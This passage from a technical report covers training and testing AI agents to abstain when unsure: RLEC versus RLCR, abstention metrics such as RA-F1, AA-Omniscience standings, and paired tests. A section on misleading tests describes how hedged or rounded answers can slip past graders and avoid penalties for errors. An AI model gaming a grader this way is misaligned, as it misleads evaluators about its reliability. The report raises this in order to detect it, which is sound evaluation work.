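RLEC does offer finer control over abstention than RLCR. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, its abstention rate rose steadily as the researchers raised the target one percentage point at a time. All of RLCR's reported confidences were multiples of 10%, so moving the threshold from 81% to 89% would not change which questions it answered.

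### Separate models or a single one

Mohamadi and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about single models. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with RLCR and applied the threshold for each penalty to the model's reported confidence. They compared the results with those of a model trained separately for that penalty. The last column shows the separate model's lead in points per hundred questions.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | RLCR: right | RLCR: wrong | Separate model: right | Separate model: wrong | Lead |
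|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.7% | 11.3% | 88.5% | 11.4% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.3% | 7.4% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 83% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 91% | 42.7% | 2.6% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 18.6 |

Part of the large gap at λ = 10 probably comes from coarse confidence reports. RLCR's results are almost the same at thresholds of 67% and 83%, but its coverage falls by about 41 percentage points at 91%. If this model also reported confidence in steps of 10%, the 91% threshold rejected every answer reported at 90%. The answers accepted at 83% but rejected at 91% were right about 92% of the time, so they were worth giving. Using the 83% threshold at λ = 10 would have cut the separate model's lead to about 12 points.

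Reported confidence was also too low in places, since answers reported at between 50% and 67% were right about 80% of the time. Using a 50% threshold at λ = 2 would have cut the separate model's lead from 4.4 points to about 1. An operator could make such corrections using another set of questions, but the separate model would still be clearly better at λ = 10.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt, chosen at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points as the penalty increased, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. The single model did slightly worse than one trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five. A model that ignores the stated penalty receives the same average reward as one trained at 3.6, so the model has to learn during training that using the prompt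 helps.

RLEC's stronger response could have several causes:

| | Mohamadi and colleagues' single model | RLEC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-4B |
| Training questions | 3,994 competition mathematics problems | 30,000, half mathematics and half HotpotQA |
| Accuracy when always answering | About 88% | About 57% |
| Risk levels in training | Five penalties | Targets from 0 to 90%, in steps of one point |
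| Rewards shrink at high targets | No | Yes, gradually |
| Length of training | 150 steps | About 590 steps |
| Change in abstention | 8 points | 30 points |

Training length is a more likely cause of the difference than group normalisation or the questions alone. RLEC's behaviour at the 90% target diverged from its behaviour at lower targets only about halfway through training, after roughly twice as many steps as Mohamadi and colleagues used in total. They also split their single model's 150 steps among five penalties, but trained each separate model on one penalty for all 150. Group normalisation can't explain the difference, because neither method divides by the standard deviation. The questions alone can't explain it either, because the separately trained models varied their abstention much more on the same mathematics problems.

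He et al. showed that one model can learn to follow many targets, but did not compare it with models trained separately for each target. Che et al. compared reported confidence with penalty-trained models that had collapsed, which are easier to outperform. The evidence at high penalties therefore favours separate models, although it comes from one 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics.

An operator with one or two high-risk uses has good reason to train a model for each. A single model is more practical for many users with different thresholds, but the operator should measure its accuracy at each setting instead of relying on the stated number. An operator who needs 80% accuracy from the smaller RLEC model on questions like those in the tests should set the target near 90%. No target in the model's training range was high enough to reach 90% accuracy.

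## Testing whether the agent abstains when it should

An agent trained with a penalty of 3, or told to aim for 90% accuracy, may not behave as those numbers imply, so the operator has to measure what it does. The test needs questions that resemble those users ask but were not in the agent's training, including some that the available evidence can't settle. The assessor runs the agent on each question with the option to abstain, then counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Questions to the user, handovers and malformed outputs need their own counts.

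These counts are enough to calculate coverage, accuracy when answering, and the score at any penalty λ. The score is the number of right answers minus λ times the number of wrong ones. Suppose that on 100 questions, agent A gets 70 right and 30 wrong, while agent B gets 55 right and 5 wrong and abstains on 40.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 60% |
| Accuracy when answering | 70% | 92% |
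| Score at λ = 0 | 70 | 55 |
| Score at λ = 0.6 | 52 | 52 |
| Score at λ = 1 | 40 | 50 |
| Score at λ = 3 | −20 | 40 |
| Score at λ = 9 | −200 | 10 |

B gives 15 fewer right answers than A and 25 fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher when λ exceeds 15/25, or 0.6. An assessor who knows only that λ is between 1 and 5 can therefore choose B. The assessor should also compare both scores with 0, the score of an agent that never answers. A's score falls below 0 when λ exceeds 2.3, the billing company's penalty, and B's does when λ exceeds 11.

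High penalties require larger tests because each error changes the score more. With 100 questions, the standard error of B's score is about 6 points at λ = 1 and 21 points at λ = 9, so the 10 points in the last row could easily be luck. Reducing the standard error at λ = 9 to about 2 points would take 10,000 questions.

### What a single score hides

Zhang and colleagues, who developed AWA-RL, rank their search agents by RA-F1, the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy when answering. Agent A scores 0.70 on both, so its RA-F1 is 0.70. Agent B has an overall accuracy of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.92 when answering, so its RA-F1 is 0.69. A therefore ranks slightly higher on RA-F1, although B scores higher at every penalty above 0.6.

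With R right answers, W wrong answers and U abstentions, the measure simplifies to

RA-F1 = R/(R + W + U/2).

RA-F1 counts an abstention as half an error. Replacing an answer with an abstention raises the score only if the answer's chance of being right is below half the current score. For an agent with an RA-F1 of 0.70, the threshold is 35%, which corresponds to a penalty of λ = 0.54. Since RA-F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 50% or the matching penalty 1. The measure suits uses in which errors do little harm.

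RA-F1 can hide large differences in how often agents answer wrongly, as Zhang and colleagues' own results show. An agent trained with no reward for abstaining had an RA-F1 of 0.556, abstained on 1.2% of questions and got 43.6% wrong. One trained with a fixed reward of 0.4 for abstaining had an RA-F1 of 0.561, abstained on 33.8% and got 19.3% wrong. With a penalty of λ = 3 for each wrong answer, they would score −76 and −11 per hundred questions.

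A score with a fixed penalty has a similar weakness. Kalai and colleagues cite a "net score" that deducts one point per error, from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing the model's safety and capability tests. One model could earn a net score of 40 with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and another with 45 right and 5 wrong. With a penalty of three points per error (λ = 3), the first would score −20 and the second 30. If a laboratory publishes the counts of right and wrong answers, readers can apply their own penalty.

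Averages over all questions can also hide which users the agent fails. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model with less knowledge of minority cultures or underrepresented groups may refuse questions about them more often. An assessor can check for this by reporting coverage and forced accuracy for each topic.

### Whether frontier models respond to a stated penalty

The 11 frontier models that mostly ignored a stated penalty in Mohamadi and colleagues' test included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The prompt set the penalty at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and told the model to maximise its expected reward, while a control version allowed abstention without mentioning a penalty. The response differed between the three question sets:

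| Question set | Questions | Response to the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 1,319 | Abstention stayed near 0 |
| MedQA, medical exams | 1,273 | No model abstained on any question at any penalty |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 448 | Several models abstained more; GPT-4o rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at λ = 100 |

Near-zero abstention can be correct. On GSM8K the models got 85% to 96% of the problems right, so most were worth answering at λ = 1. But on MedQA they got 6% to 36% of the questions wrong, so at λ = 25 and λ = 100 every model would have scored better by never answering. Even GPT-4o's increase in abstention on GPQA was far too small. At λ = 100 a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure, and no model got more than 74% of the GPQA questions right.

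The four newer models that Kalai and colleagues queried in February 2026 responded more clearly. In all cases but one, a higher stated threshold led to more abstention, and stating the threshold improved every model's score at λ = 1:

| Model | Score, rule not stated | Score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

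The finding that stated penalties barely change abstention therefore did not hold on factual questions for these four models, all released in 2025, although they still answered far too often at penalties of 3 and 9. For models released in 2026, the best available evidence is indirect, because it comes from a leaderboard where models are told to be cautious but are not told the penalty for a wrong answer.

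### AA-Omniscience and its standings

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched that leaderboard in November 2025. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, as Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*. An agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has one short answer. The model gets no search tool or documents. Its prompt includes an instruction to answer only if it is confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong.

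Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The headline score is

100 × (correct − incorrect)/(all questions),

so λ is 1, and a partially correct answer earns the same as an abstention. The prompt does not give the penalty, which leaves each model to guess how confident it needs to be.

When the benchmark launched, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 points, and a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points, mainly through higher accuracy.

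Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by less than 0.2 points on average, so the leaders have probably not just memorised published answers.

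The published figures are enough to estimate how often the first and third models answered wrongly:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | About 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | About 5% | About 22% |
| Not answered or partially right | About 37% | About 10% |
| Score at λ = 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score at λ = 3 | About 45 | About 2 |
| RA-F1 | About 0.72 | About 0.72 |

These two models differ much as agents B and A do. Fable 5.1 would score higher at any λ below about 0.5, and Carbon would score higher above that. RA-F1 doesn't distinguish them.

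The same arithmetic suggests that Gemini 3 Pro, the leader in late 2025, got about 53% of the original questions right and 40% wrong. Most of the rise from 13 points to 54 therefore came from fewer errors. Carbon's score would stay above 0 up to a λ of about 13, compared with about 3 for Fable 5.1, so at least one recent model is cautious enough for fairly high penalties on these questions. This doesn't show that Carbon would become more cautious if the prompt stated a higher penalty.

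#### The hallucination rate

The leaderboard also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. It is easy to mistake for the share of answers that are wrong. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26% because it left most questions unanswered, while GPT-5 at its high setting had a rate of 81%. Yet when the models gave a fully right or wrong answer, Haiku was right about 42% of the time and GPT-5 was right 44% of the time.

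The measure gives odd results for very accurate models. A model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, but if it had abstained on that one question, its rate would be 0. The hallucination rate also counts toward the company's overall Intelligence Index, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. From these two components combined, a model that never answers gets 5%, the same as a model that answers every question and gets half of them right.

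#### AbstentionBench

AA-Omniscience contains only questions that have answers. AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, tests whether models decline questions they should not answer, such as those with a false premise or a missing detail. Mohamadi and colleagues cite its finding that reasoning models often give a definite answer even when their reasoning expresses uncertainty. An assessor needs both kinds of question, because a model could do well on AbstentionBench by detecting false premises and still guess when it does not know a fact.

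### Paired tests for agents

Neither benchmark tests whether an agent searches, asks or hands over at the right time. Several benchmarks of longer tasks give the agent a reason to avoid unsupported claims. In Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal tasks run by Artificial Analysis, a document that meets every requirement still scores zero if it contains a material hallucination. But an agent that submits nothing also scores zero, so λ is 0 and the agent has no reason to give up on a task it would probably get wrong. AA-Briefcase, also from Artificial Analysis, provides a tool for abandoning a task, but the instructions limit its use to tasks that are impossible, for example because an input is missing.

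Paired tests examine the choice directly. The assessor runs the same question twice and changes one thing that should alter the agent's response.

#### Evidence present and deleted

The first pair keeps or removes the passage that settles the question. Suppose agents C and D abstain at these rates:

| | Evidence deleted | Evidence present | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
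| Agent D | 45% | 5% | 40 points |

A test with only the deleted version would rank C first, even though C abstains on more than half of all questions and does so almost as often when the evidence is present. Yang and colleagues found that real search agents also respond little to missing evidence. On EchoSpec's altered corpora, every model they tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the deciding passage was missing.

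A stricter measure is the share of pairs in which the agent both answers correctly with the evidence and abstains without it. An agent that abstains at random half the time, and otherwise always answers correctly, succeeds on 50% of each version but only 25% of the pairs.

Deleting the passage that contains the answer may leave the answer elsewhere in the corpus. Yang and colleagues used the question, the answer and the original passage in turn as search queries, and hid more passages until none of the results stated the answer. The agent may still know the answer from training. The assessor should count correct answers recalled from training separately, because they are ungrounded.

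#### With and without a missing detail

The second pair removes something that the user knows. For the Brannock shipyard, which closed in 1983 and again in 1991, a third version is also useful:

| Version | Best response |
|---|---|
| The user asks for the workforce at the 1983 closure | Answer |
| The user leaves out the year but can supply it | Ask, then answer |
| The user leaves out the year and doesn't know it | Give a figure for each closure, or abstain |

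The first version tests whether the agent asks needless questions, the second whether it guesses what the user meant, and the third whether it keeps asking after the user has said they can't help. For the second version, the assessor should record both whether the agent asked and whether its final answer was right, since an agent can ask a question and then ignore the reply.

#### A helper at different prices

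In the third test, the assessor states the penalty k for handing a question to a helper and varies it. The table below shows how the agent should behave when λ = 1 and the helper is right 95% of the time. The last column assumes that the agent's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

| Cost of the helper, in points | Answer when q is above | Otherwise | Share handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
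| 0.1 | 90% | Escalate | 90% |
| 0.5 | 70% | Escalate | 70% |
| 0.8 | 55% | Escalate | 55% |
| 1.0 | 50% | Abstain | 0% |

If the agent hands over the same share of questions whatever the penalty for doing so, it is ignoring the penalty. Checking individual questions is more informative. An agent that answers a question itself when the penalty for handing it over is low should not hand it over when that penalty is high. Nor should an agent that declines a question at λ = 1 answer it at λ = 9. The assessor can count these reversals to measure the agent's consistency without knowing its true chance of being right. Some reversals will come from random sampling, so the assessor should run each version several times and compare the rates.

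### Catching needless abstention by forcing an answer

To test whether the agent abstains too often, the assessor repeats the questions it declined without the option to abstain and measures the share it gets right. If that share is above the answering threshold, the agent has abstained too often. The number of abstentions alone doesn't show whether the agent could have answered.

Suppose agent B, when forced, answers 15 of its 40 declined questions correctly. At that accuracy of 37.5%, declining them was right on average for any λ above 0.6. But the 40 may still include a group of questions that B should have answered. If 10 of them were easy and B got 9 of those right, answering those 10 would have raised its score by 8 points at λ = 1 and by 6 points at λ = 3. The assessor should therefore sort the declined questions by difficulty or type, then compare B's accuracy on each group with the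 threshold.

GPT-5-mini passes this check on SimpleQA. Only about one in eleven of its extra guesses was right, so abstaining scored better on average than guessing at any penalty above about 0.1.

When a search agent abstains, the assessor should make it answer using only the evidence it had already gathered, because an agent that starts again may run different searches and find something new. If the agent does well with that evidence, it was too reluctant to answer. A second trial that allows more searches tests whether the agent gave up too soon, which is the case if it succeeds only after searching further.

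### How tests can mislead

#### Hedged text

A response such as "It was probably 410, but I can't be certain" gives an answer but hedges it. If the grader counts it as an abstention when it is wrong and as an answer when it is right, hedging removes the penalty for wrong answers. Reclassifying 10 of agent A's 30 errors as abstentions would raise its score at λ = 3 from −20 to 10. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that grading responses as right, wrong or abstained doesn't account for hedges such as "I would guess". They also note that model judges sometimes mark long, wrong responses as correct, even in mathematics.

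Vague answers can also avoid the penalty. AA-Omniscience grades "25" as partially correct when the reference answer is 24.8, so that answer scores 0. A model that is unsure of the decimal can round the figure without risking a penalty.

The assessor should decide in advance that any response containing a specific answer counts as an answer. A simple test of the grader is to take 50 responses it has marked wrong, add "I may be mistaken" to each, and check that none of the marks change when it grades them again.

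#### Wrong reference answers

One response in Mohamadi and colleagues' test shows that a result can depend heavily on the grading. In the problem, Adrien earned $40,000 four years ago, 30% more than Lylah, and his salary has since risen by 40%. Their salaries "increased simultaneously", and the task is to find their combined salary now. With a stated penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 first wrote "I don't know" in the required format, because the problem doesn't give the size of Lylah's raise. It then gave a final answer of 99,076.92.

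A program that looks for "I don't know" anywhere in the response would score it 0. The paper counts it as wrong, which would score −5. But if the question means that both salaries rose by 40%, the answer is correct and the response should score +1. Lylah earned $40,000/1.3, or $30,769.23, and 1.4 times their combined $70,769.23 is $99,076.92.

Wrong reference answers distort scores most when the penalty is high. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, an agent that answers every question correctly scores 80 per hundred questions at λ = 3, 50 at λ = 9 and 0 at λ = 19. If two of agent B's five supposed errors turned out to be right, its score at λ = 9 would rise from 10 to 30. People should therefore check every supposed error before the assessor relies on a high-penalty score. When the assessor compares several agents, all of their supposed errors need the same check, or the agent whose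 errors get more scrutiny will gain an advantage.

#### Abstention learned as a phrase

An agent can learn to say "I don't know" to one kind of question without learning to recognise when it lacks an answer, as Zhou and colleagues' model did with questions about dates. A test that uses only the kind of question found in the training set would not detect this.

A better test includes several reasons for abstaining, such as a failed search, a false premise, a missing detail and a fact nobody recorded. Each group needs answerable questions in the same style, because otherwise an agent could get full marks by declining every question on a topic, such as shipyards. The assessor should also reword the instruction that permits abstention and leave it out of some runs, because users rarely include such an instruction and, in Moon's experiments, it affected the models far more than the stated threshold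 did.
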